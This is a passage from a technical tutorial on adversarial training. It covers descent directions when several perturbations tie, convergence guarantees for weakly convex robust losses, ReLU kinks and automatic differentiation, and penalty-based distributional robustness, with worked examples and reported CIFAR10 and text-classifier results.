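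4. Find weights α₁, …, α_M, all at least 0 and summing to 1, that minimise ‖α₁v₁ + … + α_M v_M‖². The set of such weights is called the simplex.
5. Divide the resulting vector by its length and give its negative to the optimiser as the update direction.

The appendix also has an equation for a different rule, which selects the maximiser with the longest gradient for each example. At (1, 0), this rule would choose the gradient (1, 2) or (1, −2). φ rises faster along the negatives of these two gradients than along the negative of any other maximiser's gradient.

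Step 4 takes little compute once the gradients are available. The squared length is a quadratic function of the weights with coefficients vᵢ·vⱼ, so the problem has M unknowns regardless of the network's size. Steps 2 and 3 take far more compute. With 7 attack steps, ordinary robust training computes 8 gradients per example, while DDi computes 8M. DDi also has to store M gradients, each as long as the parameter vector, or recompute them.

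Latorre and colleagues give a theorem on when a finite sample yields the steepest direction. A bound of this type follows from the inequality w·u ≥ ‖w‖². Consider a single example, keep the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, and let w_M be the shortest vector in the hull of the M gradients found. Suppose that the gradient at every true maximiser lies within a distance r of this hull. Any such gradient u then satisfies

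w_M·u ≥ ‖w_M‖² − r‖w_M‖,

so the slope of φ along −w_M, per unit of distance, is at most −‖w_M‖ + r. The step descends if ‖w_M‖ is larger than r. If the M shifts are also exact maximisers, their hull lies inside C and ‖w_M‖ is at least ‖w‖, so the slope is within r of the steepest possible one. One sufficient condition for the covering assumption is that every maximiser lies within ρ of a shift the attacks found, and that ∇_θ g changes by at most r when δ moves by ρ.

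If an attack returns a shift that is only close to the maximum, its gradient may lie outside C. By the bound, including this unnecessary gradient can shorten w_M and slow the descent, possibly to a halt, but it cannot turn descent into ascent. Missing a maximiser can cause ascent, because its gradient may be far from the hull of the others.

### One set of weights for the whole batch

Batches make the covering assumption harder to satisfy. The robust loss of a batch is an average of separate maxima, so any maximiser of one example can be combined with any maximiser of another. With M shifts for each of K examples, there are M^K combinations. For M = 5 and K = 8, DDi uses five of the 390,625 combinations.

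This can matter even if the attacks find every relevant shift. Suppose a batch has two examples and the model has three parameters. The tied gradients are (1, 8, 0) and (1, −2, 0) for one example, and (1, 0, 8) and (1, 0, −2) for the other. If the first attack run returns (1, 8, 0) and (1, 0, −2), and the second returns (1, −2, 0) and (1, 0, 8), the batch averages are (1, 4, −1) and (1, −1, 4). The shortest vector on the line segment between these averages is (1, 1.5, 1.5). Each example has a tied gradient whose dot product with this vector is −2, so the robust loss rises at rate 2 when the parameters move in the direction (−1, −1.5, −1.5).

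Separate weights for each example would give (1, 0, 0), and the loss falls at rate 1 along the negative of this vector. But the optimiser would then need all KM individual gradients, whereas DDi needs only M batch averages. Pairing attack runs by their index is a compromise to reduce computation, and the single-example guarantee extends to the batch only if the M averages cover the much larger joint hull.

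### Results on a synthetic problem and CIFAR10

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with ordinary PGD training on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR10. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* shows the synthetic problem as a contour map over two parameters and plots the robust loss over 50 iterations. According to the published abstract, DDi found better directions than the PGD adversary. With only two parameters, a few attacks can represent a tie well, so the synthetic test is more a check of the geometry than of how well the method might work on large networks.

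The CIFAR10 experiment trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). To match the theory, one setting used smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and omitted momentum and BatchNorm. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past updates to the current one, and BatchNorm rescales each unit's output using its mean and variance over the current batch. In networks with smooth activations and no BatchNorm, robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable.

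In an ablation that restores the omitted elements, Cevher compares the two methods in four settings: the one covered by theory, ReLU alone, ReLU with BatchNorm, and ReLU with momentum. The advantage did not extend to the standard architecture. Latorre and colleagues report as a limitation that PGD training of networks with ReLU and BatchNorm still performs better, and say that "current theory is unable to explain this".

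The theory does explain why DDi has no guarantee in that setting. ReLU makes the parameter gradient discontinuous, and BatchNorm couples the examples, because changing one image alters the mean and variance applied to all the others. The best shift for one example therefore depends on the shifts chosen for the rest, and the maxima can no longer be found separately. But these complications also affect PGD, and they don't explain why PGD, the simpler method, performs better.

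Two features of the comparison limit what we can conclude from the early gains on smooth networks. The plots show progress per epoch, but an epoch of DDi with M attacks needs about M times as many gradients as an epoch with one attack. DDi also normalises the combined gradient, so it changes the length of each step as well as the direction. Cevher suggests that tuning by hand might improve DDi.

### DDi on text classifiers

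Later work on text showed how much the normalisation can matter. Raina, Tan, Cevher and colleagues tested DDi in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Searching over word substitutions during training is slow, so they ran PGD on the token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent pieces of text. They used DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. For evaluation, they attacked the text itself with BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which edits characters.

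DDi at first looked three times as robust as standard training on three of the four attacks. Its predictions were also extremely confident, averaging 99.97% on clean reviews compared with 97.08% for the standard model. Such high confidence interferes with the attacks, which search for edits that noticeably change the predicted probabilities. If almost every edit leaves the probability near 100%, the search has little to guide it, even though successful edits exist.

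To remove this obstacle, the researchers divided the model's output scores by a constant, called a temperature, chosen to make the model's confidence realistic on validation data. This doesn't change the predicted class. They ran the attacks on the rescaled model and then tested the resulting texts on the original one. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly under attack.

| Training | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
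|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 39.9 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| DDi | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| PGD with normalised gradients, attacked after rescaling | 33.7 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| DDi, attacked after rescaling | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

Most of the apparent gain disappeared after the rescaling. Against PWWS, DDi fell from 61.1% to 23.1%, less than three points above standard training. Normalised PGD had matched or slightly exceeded DDi on all four attacks before the rescaling. Afterwards, DDi was ahead only on TextFooler, by less than the variation between runs. Combining several attacks therefore brought no measurable benefit here.

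In further runs, the researchers traced the overconfidence to the gradient normalisation in step 5 of the algorithm. When they omitted it, DDi's average confidence on texts altered by PWWS dropped from 99.91% to 86.16%, almost the same as the standard model's 86.04%. Replacing it with gradient clipping, which shortens only gradients above a length limit, had the same effect. Standard training also became overconfident when it used normalised gradients. The CIFAR10 gains could have a similar source, though image attacks have different weaknesses and the text results are not enough to tell.

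The experiment is also a weak test of the descent direction. The training attacks move embeddings continuously, often to points that correspond to no word, while the evaluation attacks make discrete edits. DDi could therefore lower the robust loss over embedding shifts without making the model much more robust to changed words.

### How many attacks are enough?

A sample of attacks can miss the shifts needed to find a descent step. At (1, 0) in the two-parameter example, a sign-based attack never moves δ₂ from its uniformly random start. The combined step therefore fails to descend only if all M values of δ₂ are at least 1/4 or all are at most −1/4. The probability of this is 2 · (3/8)^M, which falls from 75% for one attack to 28% for two and 1.5% for five.

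Those odds get worse when many coordinates tie. If the term 2|θ₂| is replaced with a sum of 100 such terms, one for each of 100 parameters, and all of these parameters start at zero with θ₁ at 1, the steepest direction again changes only θ₁. Finding it exactly requires a weighted average of the attacks in which the 100 random coordinates cancel, which takes at least 101 attacks except by coincidence. With ten attacks, φ rises at a rate of about 15 per unit of distance, little better than about 17 with one. The example is extreme because each tied coordinate affects the gradient for a different parameter. If the tied gradients of a trained network varied in only a few directions, a small M could suffice.

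Mądry and colleagues concede that their attacks compute only approximate maximisers. Running the same attack from more starting points gives DDi more candidates, but does not guarantee that they include every maximiser. If every run stops at a local maximum that is not the true worst case, DDi finds a good direction for the losses it has sampled, but φ may still increase.

### Steps of finite length

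Even with a complete set of exact maximisers, DDi is guaranteed to lower φ only if the step is small enough. At (1, 0.01) the maximiser is unique, so DDi takes the same direction as ordinary training and can overshoot the kink in the same way. Adding the near-tied corner (1, −1), whose loss is 0.98, changes the direction to (−1, 0). An unnormalised step of size 0.1 then lowers φ from 1.02 to 0.92 instead of raising it to 1.28.

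This suggests collecting near-maximisers deliberately. Suppose that, along a step of length r, every parameter gradient has length at most L and changes by at most β per unit of distance in θ. Let w now be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at all shifts whose loss is within 2Lr of the maximum.

For any shift in this set, moving a distance r along −w lowers the loss by at least r‖w‖ − βr²/2. A shift outside the set ends more than Lr below the old value of φ, and Lr is at least r‖w‖ because w is no longer than L. Hence

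φ(new θ) ≤ φ(θ) − r‖w‖ + βr²/2,

and the step lowers φ whenever r is less than 2‖w‖/β.

DDi already includes some near-ties, because its attacks return shifts with similar but unequal losses. It lacks the finite-step guarantee because nothing ensures that it has found all shifts within the tolerance. A longer step widens the tolerance, so the attacks must cover a larger set of shifts. It also makes the method stop earlier. For φ(θ) = |θ|, the hull contains zero as soon as θ is within r of the minimum.

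## Convergence guarantees that do not need each step to descend

A convergence proof can allow steps that raise the robust loss φ, provided some other quantity falls on average. For a convex loss, that quantity is the squared distance to a minimiser. For a deep network, there is no such fixed point to measure from, but if the activation functions are smooth, the proof can track a smoothed copy of φ instead, and the resulting theorem bounds the number of steps. This theorem generally does not cover ReLU networks. For them, other theory shows where training can end up but not how long it takes.

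### Smooth activations make the robust loss weakly convex

Suppose that for every δ in S the parameter gradient of g changes by at most β per unit of distance in θ. Then φ is β-weakly convex, which means that φ(θ) + (β/2)‖θ‖² is convex.

1. Since g cannot curve downwards at a rate faster than β, the function g(θ, δ) + (β/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for every δ.
2. The maximum of these functions over δ is φ(θ) + (β/2)‖θ‖², and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

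Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) state this fact in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* and note that Rafique and colleagues had also presented it. The argument needs neither concavity in δ nor a unique maximiser.

Weak convexity gives a substitute for the subgradient inequality. If v is the parameter gradient at any maximiser, then for every θ′

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) − (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

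A downward parabola now supports φ from below, as a straight line would if φ were convex. Vectors v with this property are the subgradients of a weakly convex function. The inequality holds for whichever maximiser the attack returns, so ties need no special treatment.

Assuming a single β is restrictive, because smooth activations do not guarantee one over the whole parameter space. The loss (1 − w₁w₂)² of the two-layer network is a polynomial, but its curvature at (a, a) in the direction (1, −1) is 2 − 2a², which is −16 at (3, 3) and decreases without bound as a grows. If g is twice continuously differentiable, a finite β does exist on any bounded region, so the theory applies to training that keeps the weights within fixed bounds.

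### The Moreau envelope

For a smooth function, the length of the gradient shows how close a point is to being stationary. At a kink this measure breaks down. The slope of |θ| has size 1 at every θ except zero, however close θ comes to the minimum. In *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) point out that neither the length of the shortest subgradient nor the gap between φ and its minimum has to tend to zero during a run. They measure progress with the Moreau envelope,

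φ_λ(θ) = min over u of [φ(u) + ‖u − θ‖²/(2λ)].

The u that attains this minimum is the proximal point of θ, written θ̂. If λ is smaller than 1/β, the quadratic term outweighs any downward curvature of φ, so there is exactly one proximal point. The envelope is then differentiable even where φ has kinks, and its gradient is (θ − θ̂)/λ.

Suppose this gradient has length τ. Three things follow:

- θ̂ lies at distance λτ from θ.
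- φ(θ̂) is no larger than φ(θ).
- φ has a subgradient of length at most τ at θ̂.

The last point holds because θ̂ minimises the expression in brackets, which makes (θ − θ̂)/λ a subgradient of φ at θ̂. A small envelope gradient therefore implies that θ is near an almost stationary point, though θ itself need not be almost stationary.

The two-parameter example φ(θ) = |θ₁| + 2|θ₂| shows why the envelope is easier to work with than φ. In the earlier run with step size 0.1, every second step raised φ. With λ = 1/4, the envelope fell at each of the first eight steps, first from 0.875 to 0.855.

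The envelope has many uses outside robust training. *On the Moreau envelope properties of weakly convex functions* (2025) cites work on phase retrieval, learned regularisers for image reconstruction and Langevin sampling.

### A bound on the number of steps

Nurminskii had already shown that the stochastic subgradient method has stationary limit points on weakly convex functions, but without a rate. Davis and Drusvyatskiy supplied one by following the envelope from step to step. Let λ = 1/(2β), and let the outer step be θ⁺ = θ − ηv. The old proximal point θ̂ is one candidate in the minimum that defines φ_λ(θ⁺), so

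φ_λ(θ⁺) ≤ φ(θ̂) + β‖θ̂ − θ⁺‖² = φ_λ(θ) − 2βη v·(θ − θ̂) + βη²‖v‖².

This is the expansion from the convex distance argument, with θ̂ in place of a fixed minimiser. What remains is to show that v·(θ − θ̂) is positive. By the parabola inequality, it is at least φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) − (β/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². The function φ(u) + β‖u − θ‖² has its minimum at θ̂ and curves upwards at a rate of at least β, so φ(θ) exceeds φ(θ̂) by at least (3β/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². The product is therefore at least β‖θ − θ̂‖², and

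φ_λ(θ⁺) ≤ φ_λ(θ) − (η/2)‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² + βη²‖v‖².

Each step pulls θ towards its own proximal point, which then moves, but a target that lasts for one step is enough.

In stochastic training, v is random. The inequality still holds on average if the mean of v is a subgradient and its mean squared length is at most L². Batches can therefore be as small as one example. Let Δ be the gap between the initial envelope and the minimum of φ. Summing over T steps and choosing the best constant learning rate, η = √(Δ/(βL²T)), gives

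average of ‖∇φ_λ‖² over the run ≤ 4L√(βΔ/T).

An iterate drawn at random from the run then has an expected envelope gradient of at most τ once T reaches 16βΔL²/τ⁴. Halving τ therefore multiplies the bound by 16, a rate usually written as ε⁻⁴. Davis and Drusvyatskiy note that stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex functions has a guarantee of the same order, so the kinks the adversary creates do not worsen the exponent. For convex problems, ε⁻² steps are enough to bring the loss itself within ε of its minimum.

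The constants matter as much as the exponent. With β = 10, L = 1, Δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 3.2 million steps. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows β for a large network. The theorem applies to a random iterate or the average over the run, but practitioners normally keep the last network or the one that performs best on validation data.

### Attacks with a small error

The analysis so far assumes an exact attack. Jin and colleagues allow one that returns a shift δ̃ with g(θ, δ̃) ≥ φ(θ) − κ, where κ is the largest error. Let v now be the parameter gradient at δ̃. Since φ is a maximum,

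φ(θ̂) ≥ g(θ̂, δ̃) ≥ g(θ, δ̃) + v·(θ̂ − θ) − (β/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖²,

and g(θ, δ̃) is at least φ(θ) − κ. The lower bound on v·(θ − θ̂) therefore shrinks by κ. Carried through the sum, this adds 4βκ to the bound on the average squared gradient, which is the extra term in the theorem of Jin and colleagues.

More steps do not remove this term. With β = 10, an envelope gradient of 0.1 requires κ to be below 0.00025, however long the run. But the condition concerns only the loss at δ̃, so the bound holds even if the parameter gradient there points in a quite different direction from the gradient at the true maximiser. Near-ties, which can make a finite step raise φ, therefore barely weaken this guarantee. A later section considers attacks that miss the maximum by a wide margin.

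Jin and colleagues contrast this method with gradient descent ascent, which alternates a descent step on θ with a few ascent steps on δ and can settle into a cycle. Ordinary robust training falls between the two. It restarts the attack for each batch, but a few PGD steps give no bound on κ.

### A worked example: φ(θ) = |θ² − 1|

Davis and Drusvyatskiy illustrate their models with |x² − 1|, which is also a robust loss. Let g(θ, δ) = δ(θ² − 1) and S = [−1, 1]. The maximising δ is 1 when θ² exceeds 1 and −1 when θ² is below 1, so φ(θ) = |θ² − 1|. The parameter gradient 2δθ changes at a rate of at most 2, so β = 2. Adding θ² to φ gives the larger of 2θ² − 1 and 1, which is convex.

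The ordinary subgradient inequality fails between θ = 0.1 and the minimiser −1. At 0.1 the loss is 0.99 and its slope is −0.2, so the tangent line drawn there has height 0.99 + 0.22 = 1.21 at −1, but φ(−1) is 0. The weak convexity inequality subtracts the squared distance, 1.1² = 1.21, so the corrected bound is 0 and holds with equality. The outer step from 0.1 moves away from −1 and towards the other minimiser, 1.

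The table compares φ with its envelope for λ = 1/4.

| θ | φ(θ) | Slope of φ | Proximal point | Envelope gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −1.8 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | kink, from −2 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

At θ = 1.1 the slope of φ is 2.2, and it stays above 2 as θ approaches 1 from the right. The envelope gradient at 1.1 is only 0.4, because the proximal point is the minimiser, which is 0.1 away. As θ approaches 1, the envelope gradient shrinks in proportion to this distance.

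The envelope gradient also has size 0.4 at θ = 0.1, close to the local maximum of φ between the two minima. At that maximum, θ = 0, the envelope gradient is zero, so a run that starts there never moves and still satisfies the theorem. The guarantee therefore does not bound the robust loss where training stops.

A local maximum is easy to leave. From any start between −1 and 1 other than 0, the step multiplies θ by 1 + 2η, so with η = 0.1 a run that begins at 0.1 passes 1 after 13 steps. Weak convexity also excludes local maxima at kinks, such as the one −|θ| has at zero. But the theorem does not exclude poor local minima, and training could stay in one.

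### Downward kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is the limit of smooth networks that use the softplus function log(1 + exp(kz))/k, which approaches max(0, z) as k grows. But the slope of softplus changes at a rate of up to k/4, so β grows with k, and so does the bound on the number of steps.

Weak convexity can fail for networks with ReLU units. The function −max(0, θ) has slope 0 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. Adding (ρ/2)θ² does not change either slope at zero, so the slope still drops by 1 there. Since the slope of a convex function never drops, no value of ρ makes the sum convex. A ReLU unit produces such a kink wherever the loss falls as the unit's output rises. Kinks where the slope rises are compatible with weak convexity. Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that any convex Lipschitz function of a smooth map with a Lipschitz derivative is weakly convex, which covers the absolute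 error of a suitably smooth network.

Taking the maximum over δ sometimes removes a downward kink. In the earlier example, −|θ − δ|, the kink moves with δ, and φ is flat for θ between −1 and 1. A kink that does not depend on δ remains. For example, if g(θ, δ) = δ − max(0, θ) and S = [−1, 1], then φ(θ) = 1 − max(0, θ), which is not weakly convex.

### Does training ever land on a kink?

Mądry and colleagues claim that such points can be ignored, and a theorem supports this for ordinary training in exact arithmetic. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) states that if the initial weights and a scaling factor for the learning rate are random, then with probability one the derivative assigned to ReLU at zero never affects the training run.

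But computer rounding turns very small numbers into exact zeros. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network with hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 units on MNIST, using the same initial weights and the same batches. One copy used 0 as the derivative of ReLU at zero and the other used 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in PyTorch, the weights stayed identical until iteration 65, when the input to one of the first-layer units was exactly zero and the weights abruptly separated. In 64-bit arithmetic, the weights did not separate even after many epochs.

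To see how common this is, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a smaller network and checked whether the choice of derivative changed the gradient for any MNIST image. It changed the gradient for every set at 16 bits, 40% of sets at 32 bits and none at 64 bits. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) cites a 2023 erratum to this work, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

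At the usual precision, training therefore does sometimes meet a kink, but the claim that kinks do little harm is better supported. Affected batches were rare, and setting the derivative at a kink to the standard value of 0 gave the most stable training. Values further from zero lowered test accuracy, though BatchNorm and the Adam optimiser reduced the effect. None of these runs included an adversary.

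The function remains nonsmooth even if a run avoids every kink. Davis and Drusvyatskiy stress that the gradient still jumps between nearby points and that every limit point of the run may be a kink, so a proof has to deal with both.

### What software computes at a kink

Clarke's generalised gradient at θ has an equivalent definition that is easier to picture than the one using directional derivatives. It is the convex hull of all limits of ordinary gradients at points approaching θ where the function is differentiable. For max(0, θ) at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the generalised gradient is the interval from 0 to 1.

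Training software uses automatic differentiation instead of computing this set. It applies the rules of calculus to each elementary operation in a program, with a fixed convention for ReLU at zero. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) shows that the result depends on how the programmer writes the function. Let relu(t) = max(0, t). The expression relu(−t) + t equals relu(t) for every t, but at t = 0 TensorFlow returns the derivative 1 for relu(−t) + t and 0 for relu(t). Their difference is zero everywhere, but its computed derivative at t = 0 is 1, which is outside the Clarke set, since that set contains only 0. Subtracting this difference from t leaves the function t, with a computed derivative of 0 at t = 0, so gradient descent would stop there even though the true derivative is 1.

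To analyse such outputs, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) introduced conservative gradients in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*. A conservative gradient of a function f assigns to each θ a set D(θ), subject to mild closedness and boundedness conditions. Along every sufficiently regular path θ(t), the chain rule

d/dt f(θ(t)) = v·θ′(t)

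must hold for every v in D(θ(t)), at almost every time t. The spurious derivative 1 of the zero function passes this test. A path either spends no measurable time at zero or rests there with θ′(t) = 0, so the wrong value contributes nothing.

A conservative gradient equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, and its convex hull contains the Clarke set. Unlike Clarke's sets, conservative gradients obey the chain rule, so the outputs of automatic differentiation form a conservative gradient. For ordinary mini-batch training, Bolte and Pauwels proved that if the weights stay bounded and the learning rate at step k falls faster than 1/log k, then every limit point is stationary in this wider sense. The 2020 paper adds that random initialisation avoids the artificial stationary points with probability one.

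### An exact attack that makes ReLU training climb

Robust training adds a difficulty that conservative gradients alone do not solve. Let g(θ, δ) = θ/2 − |θ − δ| and S = [−1, 1]. For θ between −1 and 1, the unique maximiser is δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ/2 and training should lower θ. With z = θ − δ, a ReLU network can compute −|z| as −z − 2 max(0, −z). At z = 0, automatic differentiation gives this expression the derivative −1, under the usual convention that ReLU has derivative 0 at 0. The computed parameter gradient is then 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so the outer step increases θ. With small steps, the robust loss rises at every step until θ reaches 1.

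As with −|θ − δ|, an exact attack always lands on a kink. Automatic differentiation with respect to θ and δ together returns (−1/2, 1). The maximiser moves at the same rate as θ, so the true slope of φ is −1/2 + 1 = 1/2. The calculation goes wrong because the outer step uses only the first component, −1/2.

A less precise attack would do better here. If it stops slightly below θ, the parameter gradient is −1/2. If it stops slightly above, the gradient is 3/2. When both are equally likely, the average gradient is 1/2, which is the correct slope.

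### Pauwels's theorem on the ridge method

*Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* (Pauwels, 2023) analyses the ridge method, a version of the outer step that avoids this error. The method repeats two operations.

1. Find a maximiser δ at the current θ.
2. Choose a vector u such that (u, 0) belongs to the Clarke set of g with respect to θ and δ jointly, and update θ ← θ − ηu.

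The zero in (u, 0) ensures that the maximiser's movement contributes nothing to the slope. In the climbing example, the Clarke set at δ = θ consists of the vectors (1/2 + s, −s) with s between −1 and 1. The second component is zero only when s = 0, which gives the correct slope, u = 1/2. If g is smooth and the maximiser lies inside S, the gradient in δ is already zero, so the ridge method coincides with the usual outer step.

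Pauwels lets δ range over the whole space. A bounded convex S fits this setting if we replace g outside S with its value at the nearest allowed shift, minus the distance to that shift. This leaves φ the same and keeps every maximiser in S.

The theorem requires g to be locally Lipschitz and definable. The simplest definable functions are the semialgebraic ones, whose graphs are finite unions of sets described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Larger families also allow exponentials and logarithms. Each family of definable sets is closed under unions, intersections, complements and projections, and its subsets of the line are finite unions of intervals, so definable functions cannot oscillate infinitely often on a bounded interval. A ReLU network with squared error is semialgebraic, and cross-entropy adds only the exponential and the logarithm. Closure under projection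 makes φ definable whenever g and S are.

Suppose also that the step sizes tend to zero, that their sum is infinite, and that the parameters stay bounded. Pauwels then proves that φ(θ) converges along the run and that, at every limit point of the parameters, zero is in the convex hull of the vectors u that the method could choose there across all maximisers. The hull is necessary because the gradient for the maximiser that the attack returns need not be zero at a minimum, as the example of |θ| showed.

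This condition is weaker than stationarity of φ. Let g(θ, δ) = θ − δ|θ| and S = [0, 1], so that φ(θ) = θ. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. For δ = 1, u could be any value from 0 to 2, so θ = 0 meets the condition even though φ has slope 1 there. For definable functions, such spurious points occur only on finitely many surfaces of lower dimension than the parameter space.

Pauwels describes the results as "only qualitative" because the proof concerns the limit and does not bound the error after any finite number of steps. As the steps shrink, the iterates come to resemble a continuous path that follows −u. The value of φ decreases along this path unless the condition above holds, and definability implies that φ takes only finitely many values at points where it does hold. In the smooth theory the convergence rate depends on β, but definability provides no comparable constant.

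Unlike ordinary training, the theorem requires a true maximiser at every step and a gradient whose δ component is zero, which standard software does not search for. Pauwels allows the output of automatic differentiation in place of the Clarke set, but still requires the δ component to be zero, so the theorem still does not cover the climbing example.

### Failure without definability

Pauwels shows with a counterexample that definability is more than a convenience. Start with the unit square, replace it with four squares a quarter as wide, and repeat the replacement inside each of them forever. With suitable positions, the remaining set C is so thin that its projections onto a pair of tilted axes have length zero, yet its projection onto each of the original axes is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Now let

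g(θ, δ) = θ − 2 × (distance from (θ, δ) to C).

For every θ between 0 and 1, there is a δ for which (θ, δ) lies in C. The distance is then zero, and φ(θ) = θ. For all but countably many θ, this δ is the only maximiser.

On C, the Clarke set of the distance function is the entire unit disc. The ridge method may therefore use any u from −1 to 3, although the slope of φ is 1. With u = 0 it can stay at its starting point forever, and with a negative u it climbs. This g is Lipschitz and has a conservative gradient, so those two properties are not enough to make the method work.

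This happens because the maximiser δ travels back and forth over an infinite total distance as θ goes from 0 to 1, so the chain rule along regular paths no longer connects g with φ. Standard networks cannot reproduce this behaviour, because in a definable problem one can choose maximisers that jump only finitely often as a single parameter runs through an interval. But no single bound on the number of jumps holds for all networks, and training a network with very many jumps could take correspondingly long to converge.

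## Replacing the maximum with a smoother inner problem

The guarantees in the previous section hold even when the robust loss φ has kinks. Other methods change the inner problem to remove the kinks, or assume an inner problem that produces none. If the inner problem always has a single maximiser, the outer step is ordinary gradient descent, and small steps lower the loss. The loss is still non-convex in θ, so the goal is still only a stationary point. Training also often minimises a loss other than φ.

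### From the absolute value to the Huber function

The example g(θ, δ) = θδ with S = [−1, 1] has the robust loss |θ|, and at θ = 0 every shift ties. Now subtract a quadratic penalty with weight γ:

φ_γ(θ) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of (θδ − γδ²/2).

The expression in brackets is a downward parabola in δ with its peak at θ/γ. When |θ| ≤ γ, the peak lies in S and the maximum is θ²/(2γ). When |θ| is larger, the maximiser is the end of S nearer the peak and the maximum is |θ| − γ/2. As a function of θ, the maximum is the Huber function used in robust statistics, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out.

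The maximiser is now unique for every θ. It equals the derivative of φ_γ, which changes by at most 1/γ per unit of θ. At θ = 0 an exact attack must return δ = 0, so the outer step leaves θ at the minimum. The penalty lowers the loss by at most γ/2, but a small γ makes the curvature near θ = 0 high. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate converges to the minimum only if the rate is below 2γ.

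This φ_γ is also the Moreau envelope of |θ| with λ = γ. In the previous section the envelope was a tool for proofs, but here its gradient can be computed with one attack.

The same penalty turns the earlier non-convex example |θ² − 1| into the Huber function of θ² − 1. The kinks at −1 and 1 disappear, but the local maximum at zero remains.

The penalty's curvature γ must also exceed any upward curvature of g in δ. Suppose g(θ, δ) = θδ + Kδ²/2. If γ is below K, the penalised expression is still convex in δ, both ends of S attain the maximum at θ = 0, and the kink remains there. If γ exceeds K, the maximum is a Huber function of θ with γ − K in place of γ, and its curvature is at most 1/(γ − K).

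### A price on perturbations

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, apply this idea to neural networks. They drop the fixed radius and charge the adversary for each shift:

φ_γ(θ) = sup over δ of [g(θ, δ) − γ c(δ)],

where c is a transport cost such as ‖δ‖²/2. They derive this loss from a problem in which the adversary changes the whole data distribution and pays γ times the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of moving the original distribution onto the new one. For a fixed γ, that problem splits into a separate maximisation for each example.

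The analysis uses three rates of change:

- β is the most that the parameter gradient of g changes per unit of θ.
- b is the most that the parameter gradient changes per unit of δ. For a twice continuously differentiable g, it also limits how fast the input gradient changes with θ.
- K is the most that the input gradient changes per unit of δ.

If c curves upwards at least as much as ‖δ‖²/2 and γ is greater than K, the penalised objective is strongly concave in δ, meaning it curves downwards at a rate of at least γ − K in every direction. It has exactly one maximiser, and gradient ascent converges to it geometrically. The smoothness of φ_γ follows in three steps.

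1. If θ moves by t, the input gradient at the old maximiser changes by at most bt.
2. Because of the strong concavity, the new maximiser lies within bt/(γ − K) of the old one.
3. The parameter gradient changes by at most βt because θ has moved, and by at most b times the movement of the maximiser.

The gradient of φ_γ therefore changes at a rate of at most

H = β + b²/(γ − K).

The Huber example attains this bound with β = 0 and b = 1.

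Let F be the average of φ_γ over the data, Δ the gap between its initial value and its minimum, and σ² a bound on the variance of the stochastic gradient. If the attack comes within e of the maximum each time, Sinha and colleagues prove that

average of E‖∇F‖² over T steps ≤ σ√(8HΔ/T) + 2b²e/(γ − K).

To bring the gradient down to length τ, the number of steps must grow like 1/τ⁴, as it did for weakly convex losses without any penalty. This bound is better because it applies to the gradient of the training loss at the iterates themselves, whereas the earlier one only placed them near almost stationary points. Both terms in the bound grow as γ approaches K, and longer training does not shrink the second.

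The penalised loss also gives an upper bound on the original robust loss. For any shift with cost at most ρ,

g(θ, δ) ≤ g(θ, δ) + γ(ρ − c(δ)) ≤ γρ + φ_γ(θ).

A PGD attack gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, whereas this certificate gives an upper bound. With θδ as the loss, δ²/2 as the cost and ρ = 1/2, the upper bound is γ/2 + θ²/(2γ). It equals the true robust loss |θ| when γ = |θ| and exceeds it for any other γ.

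Sinha and colleagues extend the bound to unseen data by adding a statistical error term. The result holds with high probability for all θ, ρ and γ at once, and it is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the penalised attack on the training set. They concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their plots. The certificate also depends on solving the inner problem. If γ is too small and the ascent stops at a poor local maximum, the computed φ_γ is too low and the upper bound can be false.

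### Which perturbations remain affordable?

When a penalty replaces the radius, a shift δ is worthwhile for the adversary only if it raises the loss by at least γ c(δ). In their MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues used c(δ) = ‖δ‖² and set γ to 0.04 times the average image length of 9.21, or about 0.37. A shift of length 2.5 then has to raise the loss by at least 2.3, the difference in loss between a perfect prediction and a uniform guess among ten digits.

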